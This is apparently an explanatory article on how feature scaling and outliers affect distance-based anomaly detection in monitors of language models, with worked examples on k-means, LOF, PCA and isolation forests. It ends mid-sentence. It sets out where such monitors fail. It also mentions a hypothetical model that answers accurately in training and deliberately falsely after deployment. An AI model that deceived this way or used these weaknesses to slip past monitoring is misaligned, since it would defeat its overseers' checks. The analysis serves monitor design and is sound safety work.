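# Feature scaling and distance-based anomaly detection in monitors of AI systems

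## Distances, anomalies and monitors

Anomaly detection uses statistics to find observations that differ markedly from what is normal. Banks use it to find fraudulent card payments, and factories use it to find damaged products. In computer security, a popular way to find attacks is to watch a network for departures from a profile of its normal activity (Sommer and Paxson, *Outside the Closed World*, 2010). Many methods measure how far items are from a collection of normal examples and flag those that are far away. Their results depend on the sizes of the numbers that describe an item, and on any odd items in the collection. The usual remedy for the dependence on size is feature scaling, which multiplies or transforms the numbers so that their sizes or spreads are comparable.

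Researchers now apply the same methods to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, hoping to detect dangerous behaviour that nobody foresaw. It is still unclear how many of the methods' known weaknesses also apply there.

### From features to an anomaly score

A detector works on numbers, so its builder first describes each item by a fixed list of them. Each number is a feature, and the list is the item's feature vector. If the features are the number of messages and the number of web links, a conversation with 12 messages and 3 links has the vector (12, 3).

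Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance of school geometry, extended to any number of features. For two vectors x and y with D features each, it is

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_D − y_D)²]

The points (12, 3) and (9, 7) each give a length in messages and a number of links. They differ by 3 and 4, the squares of these differences add up to 25, and the distance is the square root, 5. Each feature enters the sum in its own unit, so if the builder measured length in words instead of messages, differences in length would far outweigh differences in links.

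The detector also needs a reference set, the examples that its builder treats as normal. It uses these examples to estimate centres, spreads and neighbours. For each new item, it computes an anomaly score, a number that grows as the item looks less like the reference set. This score can be, for example, the distance from the mean of the reference set or the distance to the nearest reference example. Nearest-neighbour methods often have no training phase, and the detector simply stores the reference set and compares each new item with it on arrival.

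*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point x at which p⁺(x), the probability density of normal data, is no greater than some small value τ. Density is low where normal items are sparse, so −log p⁺(x) can serve as an anomaly score. The definition is useful only if most normal data occupy a small part of the space, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. Anomalies may lie anywhere. Distance to the nearest neighbours is then an easily computed substitute for density, since an item far from its neighbours is probably in a region where normal data are sparse.

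The density p⁺ of normal conversations is unknown, so a builder has to estimate it from collected data, which may include unnoticed anomalies. Ruff and colleagues describe such data as a mixture in which a share η of the items is anomalous and the rest are normal. The presence of these anomalies is called contamination. At η = 0.02, about two in every hundred items in the reference set are of the kind the detector should flag.

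### Thresholds and errors

A score only ranks items. To act on the ranking, someone must choose a threshold, and the monitor flags every item whose score reaches it. The choice depends on the consequences of a mistake. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a fraud office has enough analysts for k alarms a day, so it takes the k highest scores. A card company that blocks cards automatically angers customers when it blocks them by mistake, so it first limits the share of false alarms.

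The table ranks ten invented conversations by anomaly score. Four of them are harmful.

| Conversation | Anomaly score | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | no |
| B | 8.4 | yes |
| C | 7.7 | yes |
| D | 6.0 | no |
| E | 5.2 | yes |
| F | 4.1 | no |
| G | 3.3 | no |
| H | 2.8 | no |
| I | 2.0 | yes |
| J | 1.1 | no |

With the threshold at 5.0, the monitor flags items A to E. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here two of six, or 33%. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, here three of four, or 75%. Raising the threshold to 7.0 lowers the false positive rate to 17% and recall to 50%.

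AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random anomalous item scores higher than a random normal one. In a test of a monitor, the harmful items count as anomalous. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table has four harmful and six harmless conversations, which form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. B and C each score higher than five harmless conversations, E scores higher than four, and I scores higher than one. The harmful conversation therefore scores higher in 15 of the 24 pairs, and the AUROC is 15/24, or about 0.63.

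A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless. Avoiding every false alarm in the table would require a threshold above 9.1, where recall is zero. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day. Ruff and colleagues write that AUROC can also look too favourable when anomalies are a very small part of the test data. For these reasons, some researchers report recall at one strict threshold. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that only 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind score above it. The false positive rate on safe conversations of an unfamiliar kind can be higher.

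### Monitors of language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) collects activations from one layer near the middle of the model, so a prompt of n tokens yields n vectors of d numbers each. Each of the d coordinates is a feature in the sense above, and the Euclidean distance formula applies to them unchanged.

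A monitor is a system that examines a deployed model's inputs, outputs or activations and flags what may be harmful. The most familiar kind is the guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect unsafe prompts and responses. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) separates these two tasks into judging a user's request and judging the reply given that request. Meta built Llama Guard, one of the best-known guard models, by fine-tuning its language model Llama 2. Such classifiers need a lot of labelled data. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that another guard model, WildGuard, was trained on 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs, with labels for 13 risk categories.

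Probes are much smaller classifiers that work on activations. A linear probe learns one weight for each coordinate, multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the products. In the version that Kramár and colleagues define, it then averages the result over all tokens and compares it with a threshold. A probe needs labelled examples too, but it takes very little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. Google DeepMind uses probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a linear probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges on for a closer check. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports a growing reliance on probes to catch malicious instructions before the agent acts. Researchers disagree about how much the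 activations add to the text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites recent studies in which predictors with access to activations did no better overall than those with only the text.

Developers can also have a second language model judge the whole transcript. This requires a written description of the harm instead of thousands of labels. It is expensive, and Kramár and colleagues note that it could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. The transcript may include the reasoning some models write out before they answer, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

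Anomaly detectors are fitted to normal examples alone, without the labels or instructions that define harm for guard models, probes and transcript readers. They score a new input by its distance from the normal examples or by how improbable it is given those examples. LatentBiopsy, the detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), takes activations from 200 safe prompts and finds their leading principal component, roughly the direction along which they vary most. It then measures the angle between this direction and the activation of each new prompt. The score is higher when that angle is less likely given the angles of the safe prompts. Feng and colleagues fit their detectors to safe conversations only. One scores a conversation by the distance of its activations from the safe ones, and another by how improbable its text is under a language model trained on safe conversations.

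Anomaly detectors are useful when examples of anomalies are scarce. Ruff and colleagues point out that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that those that do rarely cover every form an anomaly can take. For some failures of AI systems, there are no examples at all. The Alignment Research Center's note *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical model that gives accurate predictions throughout training and deliberately false ones after deployment. Its developers would have no examples of the false predictions with which to train a classifier. If a detector flagged the first false prediction as unlike anything in training, they could shut the system down and retrain it on that case, unless that prediction had already done the damage.

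ARC wants to detect a change in how the model produces its output, which is harder than detecting an odd input. A model may process an innocuous input in an abnormal way, or a strange input in the normal way. Distances between activations are at best an indirect measure of such a change.

### Far, rare and harmful

An item is far if its features place it at a great distance from the reference set. It is rare if few items like it occur in the traffic, and it is harmful if it leads to damage. An item can have any one of these properties without the other two:

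- Far only: a harmless conversation in Swahili, when the reference set is in English. Feng and colleagues made 500 of these by machine translation to test their detectors. On a service popular in Kenya and Tanzania they would be everyday traffic. Input of this kind, unlike the reference set but harmless, is benign novelty.
- Rare only: a request to convert a temperature from the Réaumur scale, which hardly anyone has used for a century. In wording and length it nearly matches the thousands of Celsius and Fahrenheit questions that a reference set would contain.
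- Harmful only: a request for help in breaking into a server, phrased like the work of a security team. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse for their study partly because harmful prompts there closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. If attackers send such requests every day, some are probably in the reference set already.

A detector built only from a reference set can catch harm only when it is far from that set, and that distance depends on the features. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a picture of a dog whose coat resembles a certain cat's can be closer to that cat's picture, pixel by pixel, than pictures of different cat breeds are to one another. Features that recorded whiskers and slit pupils would put the dog farther from the cats, but nobody has a general method for finding such features without labels.

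### The argument for inherited failure

The argument for expecting old failures in the new monitors has four premises. Below, "outlier" means an example in the reference set that lies far from the rest, whether or not it is harmful.

1. The ranking that a distance method produces depends on feature scale and on outliers in the reference set.
2. Monitors compute distances on features of unequal scale, from reference sets with outliers.
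3. The remedies in use do not remove this dependence.
4. The errors that monitors make come from this dependence and not from a missing signal.

Therefore monitors inherit the failures of distance-based anomaly detection.

Premise 1 is about the methods themselves, and the effect it describes can be large. Ruff and colleagues built a detector of thyroid disease using six measurements per patient. Its best AUROC on validation data rose from 0.839 to 0.986 after they scaled the features, although those data contained only nine labelled cases of disease. Premise 2 is about practice, and it need not hold everywhere. Ruff and colleagues also studied photographs of wood, in which every pixel value lies between −1 and +1, and they left the scale unchanged.

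Premise 3 is about procedures such as standardisation, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Builders estimate both from the reference set, including its outliers. One remedy in use would refute the premise if, once it was applied, neither the original units nor a few odd examples made any real difference to the ranking.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The alternative explanation is that the features carry no trace of the harm, as pixels may carry little trace of the difference between a dog and a cat, in which case scaling won't help. Researchers can test this by rescaling the features or removing the outliers while changing nothing else. If the errors shrink, scale or outliers caused them. If the errors remain, the next step is to train a classifier with labels on the same features. The signal is probably missing if that classifier also fails,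 but if it succeeds, the features contain a signal that the detector doesn't use. Some false alarms fit neither explanation, because a harmless Swahili conversation may be far from an English reference set on any sensible scale.

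## How feature scale decides clusters, neighbours and projections

Premise 1 makes two claims, one about feature scale and one about outliers. The claim about scale follows almost directly from the formula for Euclidean distance. If a builder multiplies feature j by a number s_j, every difference in that feature grows by the factor s_j, and its term in the squared distance grows by s_j²:

d²(x, y) = s₁²(x₁ − y₁)² + s₂²(x₂ − y₂)² + … + s_D²(x_D − y_D)²

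A change of unit is a multiplication of this kind, so a choice of units is a choice of weights.

Suppose a monitor describes each conversation by its length in tokens and its number of tool calls (requests a model sends to outside software). A new conversation, the query, has 1,000 tokens and 2 tool calls. The reference set contains conversation A, with 1,010 tokens and 9 calls, and conversation B, with 1,100 tokens and 2 calls.

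| Unit of length | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| tokens | 12.2 | 100 | A |
| thousands of tokens | 7.0 | 0.1 | B |

The conversations are the same in both rows. The two distances are equal when the unit is about 14 tokens, and B is nearest for any larger unit. A programmer who stores lengths in thousands to make a chart easier to read also cuts the weight of length by a factor of a million. Multiplying both features by the same constant would not change the ranking, which depends only on the ratio between the weights.

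Over a whole data set, a feature's influence also depends on how much it varies. Averaged over all pairs of items, the squared difference in a feature is twice that feature's variance, so its share of the average squared distance is its variance divided by the sum of all the variances. *Cluster analysis in the book “The elements of statistical learning”* (Liao, 2019) reproduces the derivation from that textbook, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. If length has a standard deviation of 500 tokens and tool calls have one of 3, the variances are 250,000 and 9, and length accounts for more than 99.99% of the average squared distance. If length is measured in thousands of tokens instead, it accounts for 2.7%.

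### Clusters

The k-means algorithm sorts items into K groups, or clusters, each with a centre. It looks for the grouping that makes the following sum as small as possible, where z_l is the centre of cluster l:

P = Σ over clusters l, Σ over items x in l, Σ over features v, of (x_v − z_lv)²

The algorithm picks K items at random as the first centres and then alternates two steps:

1. Assign each item to the cluster with the nearest centre.
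2. Move each centre to the mean of the items in its cluster.

The algorithm stops when no item changes cluster. This must happen eventually, because the sum P never rises and the number of possible groupings is finite (de Amorim and Makarenkov, 2020, *Improving cluster recovery with feature rescaling factors*). The result may still be far from the best grouping, so users usually run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the smallest P.

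Scale affects step 1 because the weights determine what counts as nearest. It has no further effect in step 2, because the mean of the rescaled values is the rescaled mean. For example, four conversations might have 1,000 tokens and no tool calls, 1,000 tokens and ten calls, 1,100 tokens and no calls, and 1,100 tokens and ten calls. If length is measured in tokens, grouping them by length gives P = 100 and grouping them by tool calls gives P = 10,000, so the best two clusters are the short and the long conversations. If length is measured in thousands of tokens, grouping by length still gives P = 100, but grouping by tool calls gives P = 0.01, so the best two clusters are the conversations with tool calls and those without.

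An anomaly detector built on k-means typically scores a new item by its distance to the nearest cluster centre. Feature scale affects both where the algorithm places the centres and the distances the detector then measures.

### Neighbours and local density

The k-nearest-neighbour score of an item is its distance to the k-th closest example in the reference set. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single stray example. Feature scale affects both which examples count as neighbours and how far away they are.

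Kandanaarachchi, Muñoz and colleagues (2019), in *On normalization and algorithm selection for unsupervised outlier detection*, prove that scaling can cause a normal item to rank above a true outlier. They write the squared differences between an item and its k-th neighbour as a vector y, with one entry per feature, and the feature weights as a vector w. The squared distance is the sum of the entries of y, each multiplied by its weight in w. For example, if y is (4, 100) for an outlier and (25, 1) for a normal item, weights of 1 give squared distances of 104 and 26, and the outlier ranks first. Dividing the second feature by 10 lowers its weight to 0.01. If the k-th neighbours stay the same, the squared distances become 5 and about 25, and the normal item ranks first.

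Their general condition uses the angle θ between y and w. The outlier falls below the normal item when

‖y_outlier‖ / ‖y_normal‖ < cos θ_normal / cos θ_outlier

In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 20. An item can be very unusual and still score low if it is unusual in features with little weight.

The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues proposed in 2000, compares the density around an item with the density around its neighbours. It is useful when some normal regions are much denser than others, because a gap that is ordinary in a sparse region may be remarkable in a dense one. The computation has four steps:

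1. Find the k nearest reference examples of the item p. The distance from any item to its k-th neighbour is its k-distance.
2. For each neighbour o, take the larger of the distance from p to o and the k-distance of o. This is the reachability distance, and it prevents near-duplicates from producing enormous densities.
3. Average these reachability distances and take the reciprocal. The result is the local density of p.
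4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of p.

A score near 1 means p's region is about as dense as those of its neighbours, and a score well above 1 means it is much sparser. If the builder multiplies all features by 1,000, every distance grows a thousandfold and every density shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio in step 4 stays the same.

Multiplying a single feature by a constant can change the LOF, because the score corrects for differences in density between regions but not for differences in scale between features. Suppose k is 1 and the earlier reference set gains two conversations: A′, with 1,011 tokens and 9 calls, and B′, with 1,200 tokens and 2 calls. With length in tokens, the query's nearest neighbour is A, at a distance of 12.2. A is at distance 1 from its own nearest neighbour, A′, so the query's LOF is 12.2, which makes it a clear outlier.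 With length in thousands of tokens, the query's nearest neighbour is B. The query is 0.1 from B, and B is 0.1 from B′, so the query's LOF is exactly 1.

### Projections

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many features with a few directions. The first principal component is the direction along which the data have the greatest variance. The second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. A detector can keep the first few components, rebuild each item from them and use the distance between the item and its reconstruction as the anomaly score. Normal items usually lie close to their reconstructions.

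PCA maximises variance, which depends on each feature's unit, so the choice of unit can determine which anomalies a PCA-based detector finds. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 10,000. The first component is then the second feature, which accounts for 99.99% of the variance. If the detector keeps only this component and scores items by reconstruction error, an item five standard deviations from the mean in only the first feature scores 5. An item five standard deviations out in only the second feature scores 0, because the component reproduces it perfectly. If the first feature is instead expressed in a unit a thousand times smaller, its variance becomes 1,000,000 and it becomes the first component. The first item then scores 0 and the second scores 500.

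If two features each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, the variance is the same in every direction, so the choice of first component is arbitrary. If their correlation is ρ, the first component accounts for (1 + |ρ|)/2 of the total variance. Once every feature has been scaled to variance 1, PCA depends only on the correlations between features.

*Importance of Feature Scaling*, a tutorial for the scikit-learn software library, uses chemical measurements of 178 wines from three growers. Without scaling, the amount of the amino acid proline dominates the first principal component, with a weight about a hundred times that of the other features. The tutorial then trains a classifier on the first two components. The classifier correctly identifies 19 of the 54 test wines (35.19%) without scaling and 52 (96.30%) with it. Some of the gap may come from the classifier, because its penalty on large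 coefficients also depends on scale.

### Why trees are almost unaffected

Isolation forests, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, find anomalies without computing distances. The algorithm builds each tree from a random sample of the data. It picks a random feature and splits the items at a random value between that feature's smallest and largest values. It repeats this within each part until every item is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual items end up alone after few splits. An item's score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits it needs across the trees and c is the average expected for a sample of that size.

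Multiplying a feature by 1,000 also multiplies its minimum, its maximum and every possible split value by 1,000. The same items fall on the same sides with the same probabilities, so the feature's units make no difference. Nonlinear transformations, such as logarithms, can change these probabilities. Among the values 1, 10 and 1,000, the first split separates 1,000 from the others with a probability of 990/999, or 99%. After a base-10 logarithm, the values are 0, 1 and 3, and the probability falls to 67%.

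Ordinary decision trees learn from labels and choose the splits that best separate the classes. These splits depend on little more than the order of the values, and scikit-learn describes tree-based models as "(almost) not affected" by scaling.

A method that is unaffected by the units of its features can still make heavy use of uninformative ones. An isolation forest splits on each feature equally often, so if only 2 of 100 features carry any trace of an anomaly, about 98% of its splits use the other 98.

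### The usual remedies

The formula for standardisation is:

x′ = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Min-max scaling maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1:

x′ = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The subtraction cancels out when a detector compares two items, so only the division affects distances. Standardisation weights each feature by 1 over its variance, and min-max scaling weights it by 1 over its squared range. Both make the original units irrelevant. Measuring length in thousands of tokens instead of tokens, for example, divides the values, their standard deviation and their range by 1,000, so the scaled differences stay the same. Premise 3 is therefore false about units for any monitor that scales each feature in one of these ways.

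The reference set now determines the weights. With the earlier standard deviations of 500 tokens and 3 calls, the query is 2.3 from A and 0.2 from B, so B is nearest. If the reference set had instead contained conversations of nearly equal length but very different tool use, with standard deviations of 20 tokens and 10 calls, the query would be 0.9 from A and 5 from B, and A would be nearest. The means, spreads and ranges are also estimates, which a few outliers in the reference set can distort.

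The choice of scaler can change which points are nearest neighbours. Kandanaarachchi and colleagues drew 100 random points from a uniform distribution, scaled them in four ways (standardisation, min-max scaling and two kinds of robust scaling) and counted the points whose nearest neighbour was not the same under all four. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the share rose from 5% with 2 features to 25% with 20, and to 30% with 20 features and one added outlier. This is a mild test because all the features had the same distribution. With unlimited data, the four scalers would have differed only by a constant factor, and every nearest neighbour would have stayed the same. The 25% figure came from errors in estimating the features' spreads from 100 points. Real features have distributions of different shapes, which adds another source of difference between the scalers.

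### When standardising hides the groups

De Amorim, Cavalcanti and Cruz (2022), in *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance*, tested five scaling techniques with 20 classification algorithms on 82 data sets. In most cases, performance differed significantly between the best and worst techniques, and a poor choice could be worse than no scaling at all. They write that most researchers scale by default, whatever the algorithm or data set, though only 16 of the 50 highly cited papers they checked mentioned doing it. Their classifiers learned from labels, so the results apply to anomaly detectors only by analogy.

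*The Elements of Statistical Learning* gives an example in which standardising the features makes clustering worse. K-means with two clusters found two well-separated groups in raw simulated data, but mixed them up after standardisation because they were no longer clearly apart. A feature that separates groups has a large spread as a result, and standardisation divides by that spread, so the most useful feature loses the most weight.

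David's blog post *Feature standardization considered harmful* reproduces the effect with 100 points, half of them around −3 and half around +3 on the first feature. Within each group, both features have a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the groups adds 9 to the first feature's variance, bringing it to about 10. The second feature has a variance of 1 and carries no information about the groups. Standardising lowers the first feature's share of the average squared distance from 91% to 50%, and in David's run k-means then failed to find the groups.

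Standardising made the correct grouping harder to find but left the groups separated, so David's conclusion that it destroyed the separation is too strong. Along the first feature, the centres are six within-group standard deviations apart both before and after standardising. The correct grouping also still has the lower expected k-means sum of squares, at about 1.10 per point against 1.36 for a split along the second feature. In the raw data the figures are 2.0 and 10.4. David ran the algorithm from a single random start, so it probably stopped at a poor solution that more starts would have avoided.

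In this example, standardisation harms anomaly detection even if k-means finds the right groups. Suppose a new item lies exactly halfway between the groups, where there are almost no normal data. In the raw data, it is 3 from the nearest centre, while a typical group member is about 1.4 from its own centre. After standardisation, these distances are 0.95 and 1.05, so the new item looks slightly more normal than a typical group member.

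### Scaling that favours informative features

If ordinary scaling shrinks features because they separate groups, it might be better to divide by the spread within groups. *Pooled variable scaling for cluster analysis* (Raymaekers and Zamar, 2020) proposes running k-means on each feature separately, with a statistical test to choose the number of clusters. The feature is then divided by its pooled standard deviation, which measures the spread of values around their own cluster centres. A feature without visible groups is divided by its ordinary standard deviation. For David's points, the pooled standard deviation of both features is about 1, so the scaling would leave the data nearly unchanged.

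Raymaekers and Zamar compared six scaling options, including no scaling, in a simulation. They varied the number of informative features from 2 to 10 and the number of clusters from 2 to 5. For every informative feature, they added up to 20 noise features, which don't help to separate the clusters. They also used two degrees of separation between clusters, two kinds of noise, and data with and without outliers, for a total of 1,280 settings with 100 data sets each. They measured success by the adjusted Rand index, which compares the clusters found with the true groups. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random grouping.

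The pooled scalers did best overall, especially with many noise features. Scaling by the standard deviation or the mean absolute deviation suffered most from added noise, while scaling by the range did fairly well. Leaving the data unscaled worked about as well as standardising, but the simulated features had similar units to begin with. Raymaekers and Zamar warn that a single noise feature with a huge variance can ruin clustering on unscaled data.

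The paper's real examples show the same pattern. On Fisher's classic measurements of 150 iris flowers, k-means reached an index of 0.73 without scaling, 0.62 after standardisation, 0.72 after division by the range and 0.89 after pooled scaling. The difference comes from the two petal measurements, which separate the species well and have pooled standard deviations less than a quarter of their ordinary ones. In data on 496 genes from 65 breast tumour samples, the pooled scale differed from the ordinary standard deviation for only eight genes. Those eight were enough to reduce the misclassified tumours to two with one common clustering method, while the other scalers broke up the largest tumour group. With another method, division by the range misclassified only one tumour and pooled scaling two.

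Scaling by the range also has a weakness. De Amorim and Makarenkov generated data sets of 1,000 items with three clusters and six informative features, then added three noise features that were either normally distributed or uniform. The table gives the average adjusted Rand index of k-means on 50 data sets per row.

| Added noise features | Min-max scaling | Standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.51 | 0.51 |
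| three, bell-shaped | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| three, uniform | 0.04 | 0.46 |

Min-max scaling fails with the three uniform noise features because their values are spread evenly across the whole range. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, a uniform feature has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. An informative, bell-shaped feature with 1,000 values typically spans about 6.5 standard deviations, so its variance after the same scaling is only about 0.024. Each noise feature therefore has about three and a half times the influence of an informative one.

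On 18 real data sets, de Amorim and Makarenkov found that a variant of min-max scaling did best overall. Standardisation gave the highest index on only four of them, although it looks safer on the evidence above. The best scaler depends on the shapes of the informative features and of the noise, and a builder without labels doesn't know which features are informative and which are noise.

De Amorim and Makarenkov's own method estimates from the clusters how much each feature should count. It starts with a version of k-means that learns a weight for each feature in each cluster, with larger weights where the cluster's items lie closer together on that feature. In the simplest version, if the squared deviations in a cluster add up to 1 for one feature and 4 for another, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The method multiplies each item's features by the weights of its cluster and clusters the rescaled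 data. On the min-max data with three uniform noise features, a closely related scaling had given ordinary k-means the same index of 0.04, and the new weights raised it to 0.50.

That figure is too optimistic, because the researchers used the true groups to choose good values for the method's two exponents on each data set. With a single pair of exponents that worked well on average for this kind of data, the index was 0.41, which is still a large gain. Without noise features, the index rose only from 0.52 with ordinary k-means to 0.53, so the method mainly helps when there are noise features.

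Using feature weights that differ between clusters would be an extra difficulty for a monitor, because it would have to assign each new conversation to a cluster before rescaling the conversation's features. An anomaly belongs to none of the clusters but would still get the weights of one of them.

### A study that seems to favour no scaling

In *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, Hamon, Lemaire and colleagues (2025) report that normalisation did not help. They cut recordings such as heart traces and server measurements into short windows and looked for anomalous windows with isolation forests and LOF. In a preliminary test on 94 recordings, they compared skipping normalisation with standardisation, min-max scaling and a robust method. They pooled the results of the two detectors and ranked the four options in 16 combinations of data, window size and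 representation. Skipping normalisation had the best mean rank outright in 11 of the 16.

This is only weak evidence about feature scaling, because the test rescaled the values *within each window*. Those values already share a unit, so there was no mismatch in units to correct. Rescaling each window also removes the signal's level and amplitude. A heartbeat twice the normal height looks the same as a normal one once both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, even though its height may be the only abnormal thing about it.

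Hamon and colleagues tested feature scaling separately. They described each window by up to 777 computed features, such as averages and measures of periodicity, and scaled each feature across all windows. Scaling nearly always improved LOF on two of the four groups of data. It consistently improved LOF on a third, enough for LOF to do better on the computed features than on the original values. On the fourth group, the heart recordings, scaling made LOF worse. Isolation forests needed no normalisation, as expected from how they are built.

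### What the values alone cannot decide

Two imaginary services have identical reference sets but need different feature weights. On the first, attackers make the model call an unusual number of tools. On the second, they hide instructions in very long messages. Each monitor receives two new conversations, one three standard deviations above the mean in tool calls and the other four standard deviations above the mean in length. After standardisation, the long conversation gets the higher score on both services, which is correct only on the second. Another scaler might reverse the order, but any rule that uses only the reference set gives both services the same weights, so it will be wrong on one of them.

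The missing information has to come from outside the reference set. The textbook recommends careful thought about each problem and says the choice of distance matters far more than the choice of clustering algorithm. A few labelled anomalies can also help, because a builder can check how highly each scaling ranks them. Pooled scaling and cluster weights assume that the features that matter are the ones that form tight groups. This is reasonable for irises, where the groups are the species the researcher wants to find, but doubtful for a monitor, since English and Swahili conversations may form two very tight groups that have nothing to do with harm. The scikit-learn documentation also warns that if the small-scale features are noise, scaling can make predictions worse by giving them more influence.

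This weakens the rescaling test of premise 4. If a monitor's errors remain after standardisation, scale may still be the cause, because standardisation is only one of infinitely many ways to weight the features and can be worse than the original weighting. The classifier trained with labels is a more reliable check because it learns its own weight for each feature.

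## How outliers distort scales, centres and axes

After standardisation or min-max scaling, the reference set determines each feature's weight. The second claim in premise 1 is that a detector's ranking also depends on outliers in that set. Outliers can change the ranking by inflating the estimated spreads, moving the centres, rotating the principal components or serving as neighbours for other anomalies.

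### Masking, swamping and breakdown

*On Classification from Outlier View* (Hsiao, 2009) compares rules for finding outliers on several small data sets, one of which is 3, 4, 7, 8, 10, 949 and 951. Suppose these are the numbers of web links in seven reference conversations. The last two are outliers because they lie far from the rest. They are contamination only if the monitor should flag such conversations, for example because someone was using the model to build spam pages, and not if they are harmless lists of bookmarks. A formula for the spread gives the same result in either case. Ruff and colleagues describe a similar distinction using cats. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an unusual cat but still a cat, while a dog comes from a different population.

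The seven values have a mean of 276 and a standard deviation of 460. The two outliers are about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold of 2 or 3 misses both. This effect is called masking, where outliers inflate the estimated spread or move the centre enough that they or other outliers go undetected.

Swamping is the opposite error, in which a detector flags normal points because outliers have moved the centre. Suppose the monitor flags any conversation more than 100 links from the mean, a threshold its builder fixed long ago. The five ordinary conversations have a mean of 6.4 links, and all lie within 4 links of it. The two outliers move the mean to 276, which leaves all five more than 260 links away, so the monitor flags them.

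The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that can make the estimate useless when replaced with arbitrary values. A centre becomes useless when it can move without limit, and a spread when it can grow without limit or shrink to zero. A single bad value can ruin the mean or the standard deviation, so their breakdown point is practically zero in a large data set. The median has a breakdown point of 50%, and the interquartile range (the 75th percentile minus the 25th) has one of 25%.

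In the example, 29% of the values are outliers. The boxplot rule flags anything more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the two quartiles. The upper quartile falls between 10 and 949, so the upper limit is about 1,190 and the rule flags nothing. The median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their median, has a breakdown point of 50%, meaning outliers can't make it arbitrarily large unless they make up at least half the data. The median is 8 and the MAD is 4. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The scaled MAD is 5.9, and the value 951 is 159 scaled MADs above the median.

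### How large a standardised value can be

There is a limit to how unusual one item can look when it belongs to the sample that sets the scale. Let d be the item's deviation from the mean of n values. All deviations add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations add up to −d. Their squares are smallest when they are all equal, and then add up to d²/(n − 1). The sum of all squared deviations is therefore at least

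d² + d²/(n − 1) = d² · n/(n − 1)

The variance s² is this sum divided by n − 1, so

d/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n

When the mean and sample standard deviation are calculated from the same 10 values, no z-score can exceed 9/√10, or about 2.85, in absolute value. A threshold of 3 therefore can't flag any outlier, however extreme. At least 11 values are needed for a z-score to exceed 3.

Hsiao reports that the rule based on the mean and standard deviation found no outliers in any of five data sets, four with 10 values and one with 7. The reported results are consistent only with a threshold of 3 standard deviations, and no value in a set of 10 or fewer can be more than 3 standard deviations from the set's mean. One set contains ten blood pressure readings, nine between 75 and 95 and one of 40. The reading of 40 is 7.1 standard deviations below the mean when the mean and standard deviation are calculated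 from the other nine readings, but only 2.6 below when it is included.

A larger reference set raises the limit for a single outlier, but not for a fixed share of outliers. Suppose normal values have mean 0 and variance 1, and a share ε of the reference set is centred at Δ, also with variance 1. The overall mean is εΔ. The overall variance is the variance within the two groups plus the variance between their centres, or 1 + ε(1 − ε)Δ². The standardised value at the centre of the outliers is then

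z = (1 − ε)Δ / √(1 + ε(1 − ε)Δ²)

As Δ grows, the 1 under the root becomes negligible, and z approaches √((1 − ε)/ε) from below. For ε = 1/n, this limit is √(n − 1), which is also the limit for a single outlier when the variance formula divides by n instead of n − 1.

If 99% of a reference set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% are outliers at 20, the whole set has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2.23. The outliers then score 8.9 instead of 20, which is still above a threshold of 3. But a new item at 5 scores 2.2 instead of 5, so the monitor doesn't flag it.

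Standardising a single feature keeps its values in the same order, so outliers can't change a ranking by high values or its AUROC. They can distort the ranking when features are combined. In the example, outliers have increased the feature's variance almost fivefold, which cuts its weight in the squared distance to about a fifth. Items unusual in that feature then rank lower, and items unusual in other features rank higher.

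### Ranges, clusters, axes and neighbours

Outliers distort min-max scaling more than standardisation. If a feature's normal values run from 0 to 10 and one reference item has the value 1,000, min-max scaling puts the normal values between 0 and 0.01. The feature's weight falls by a factor of 10,000, however large the reference set is. With standardisation, the same outlier reduces the weight by a factor of about 120 among 1,000 evenly spread values, but by only about 11% among a million.

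In k-means, one distant point can occupy a whole cluster. Take 100 values of one feature in two equal groups, centred at −3 and +3 and each with variance 1, and add an outlier at M. With k = 2, the algorithm has two main options:

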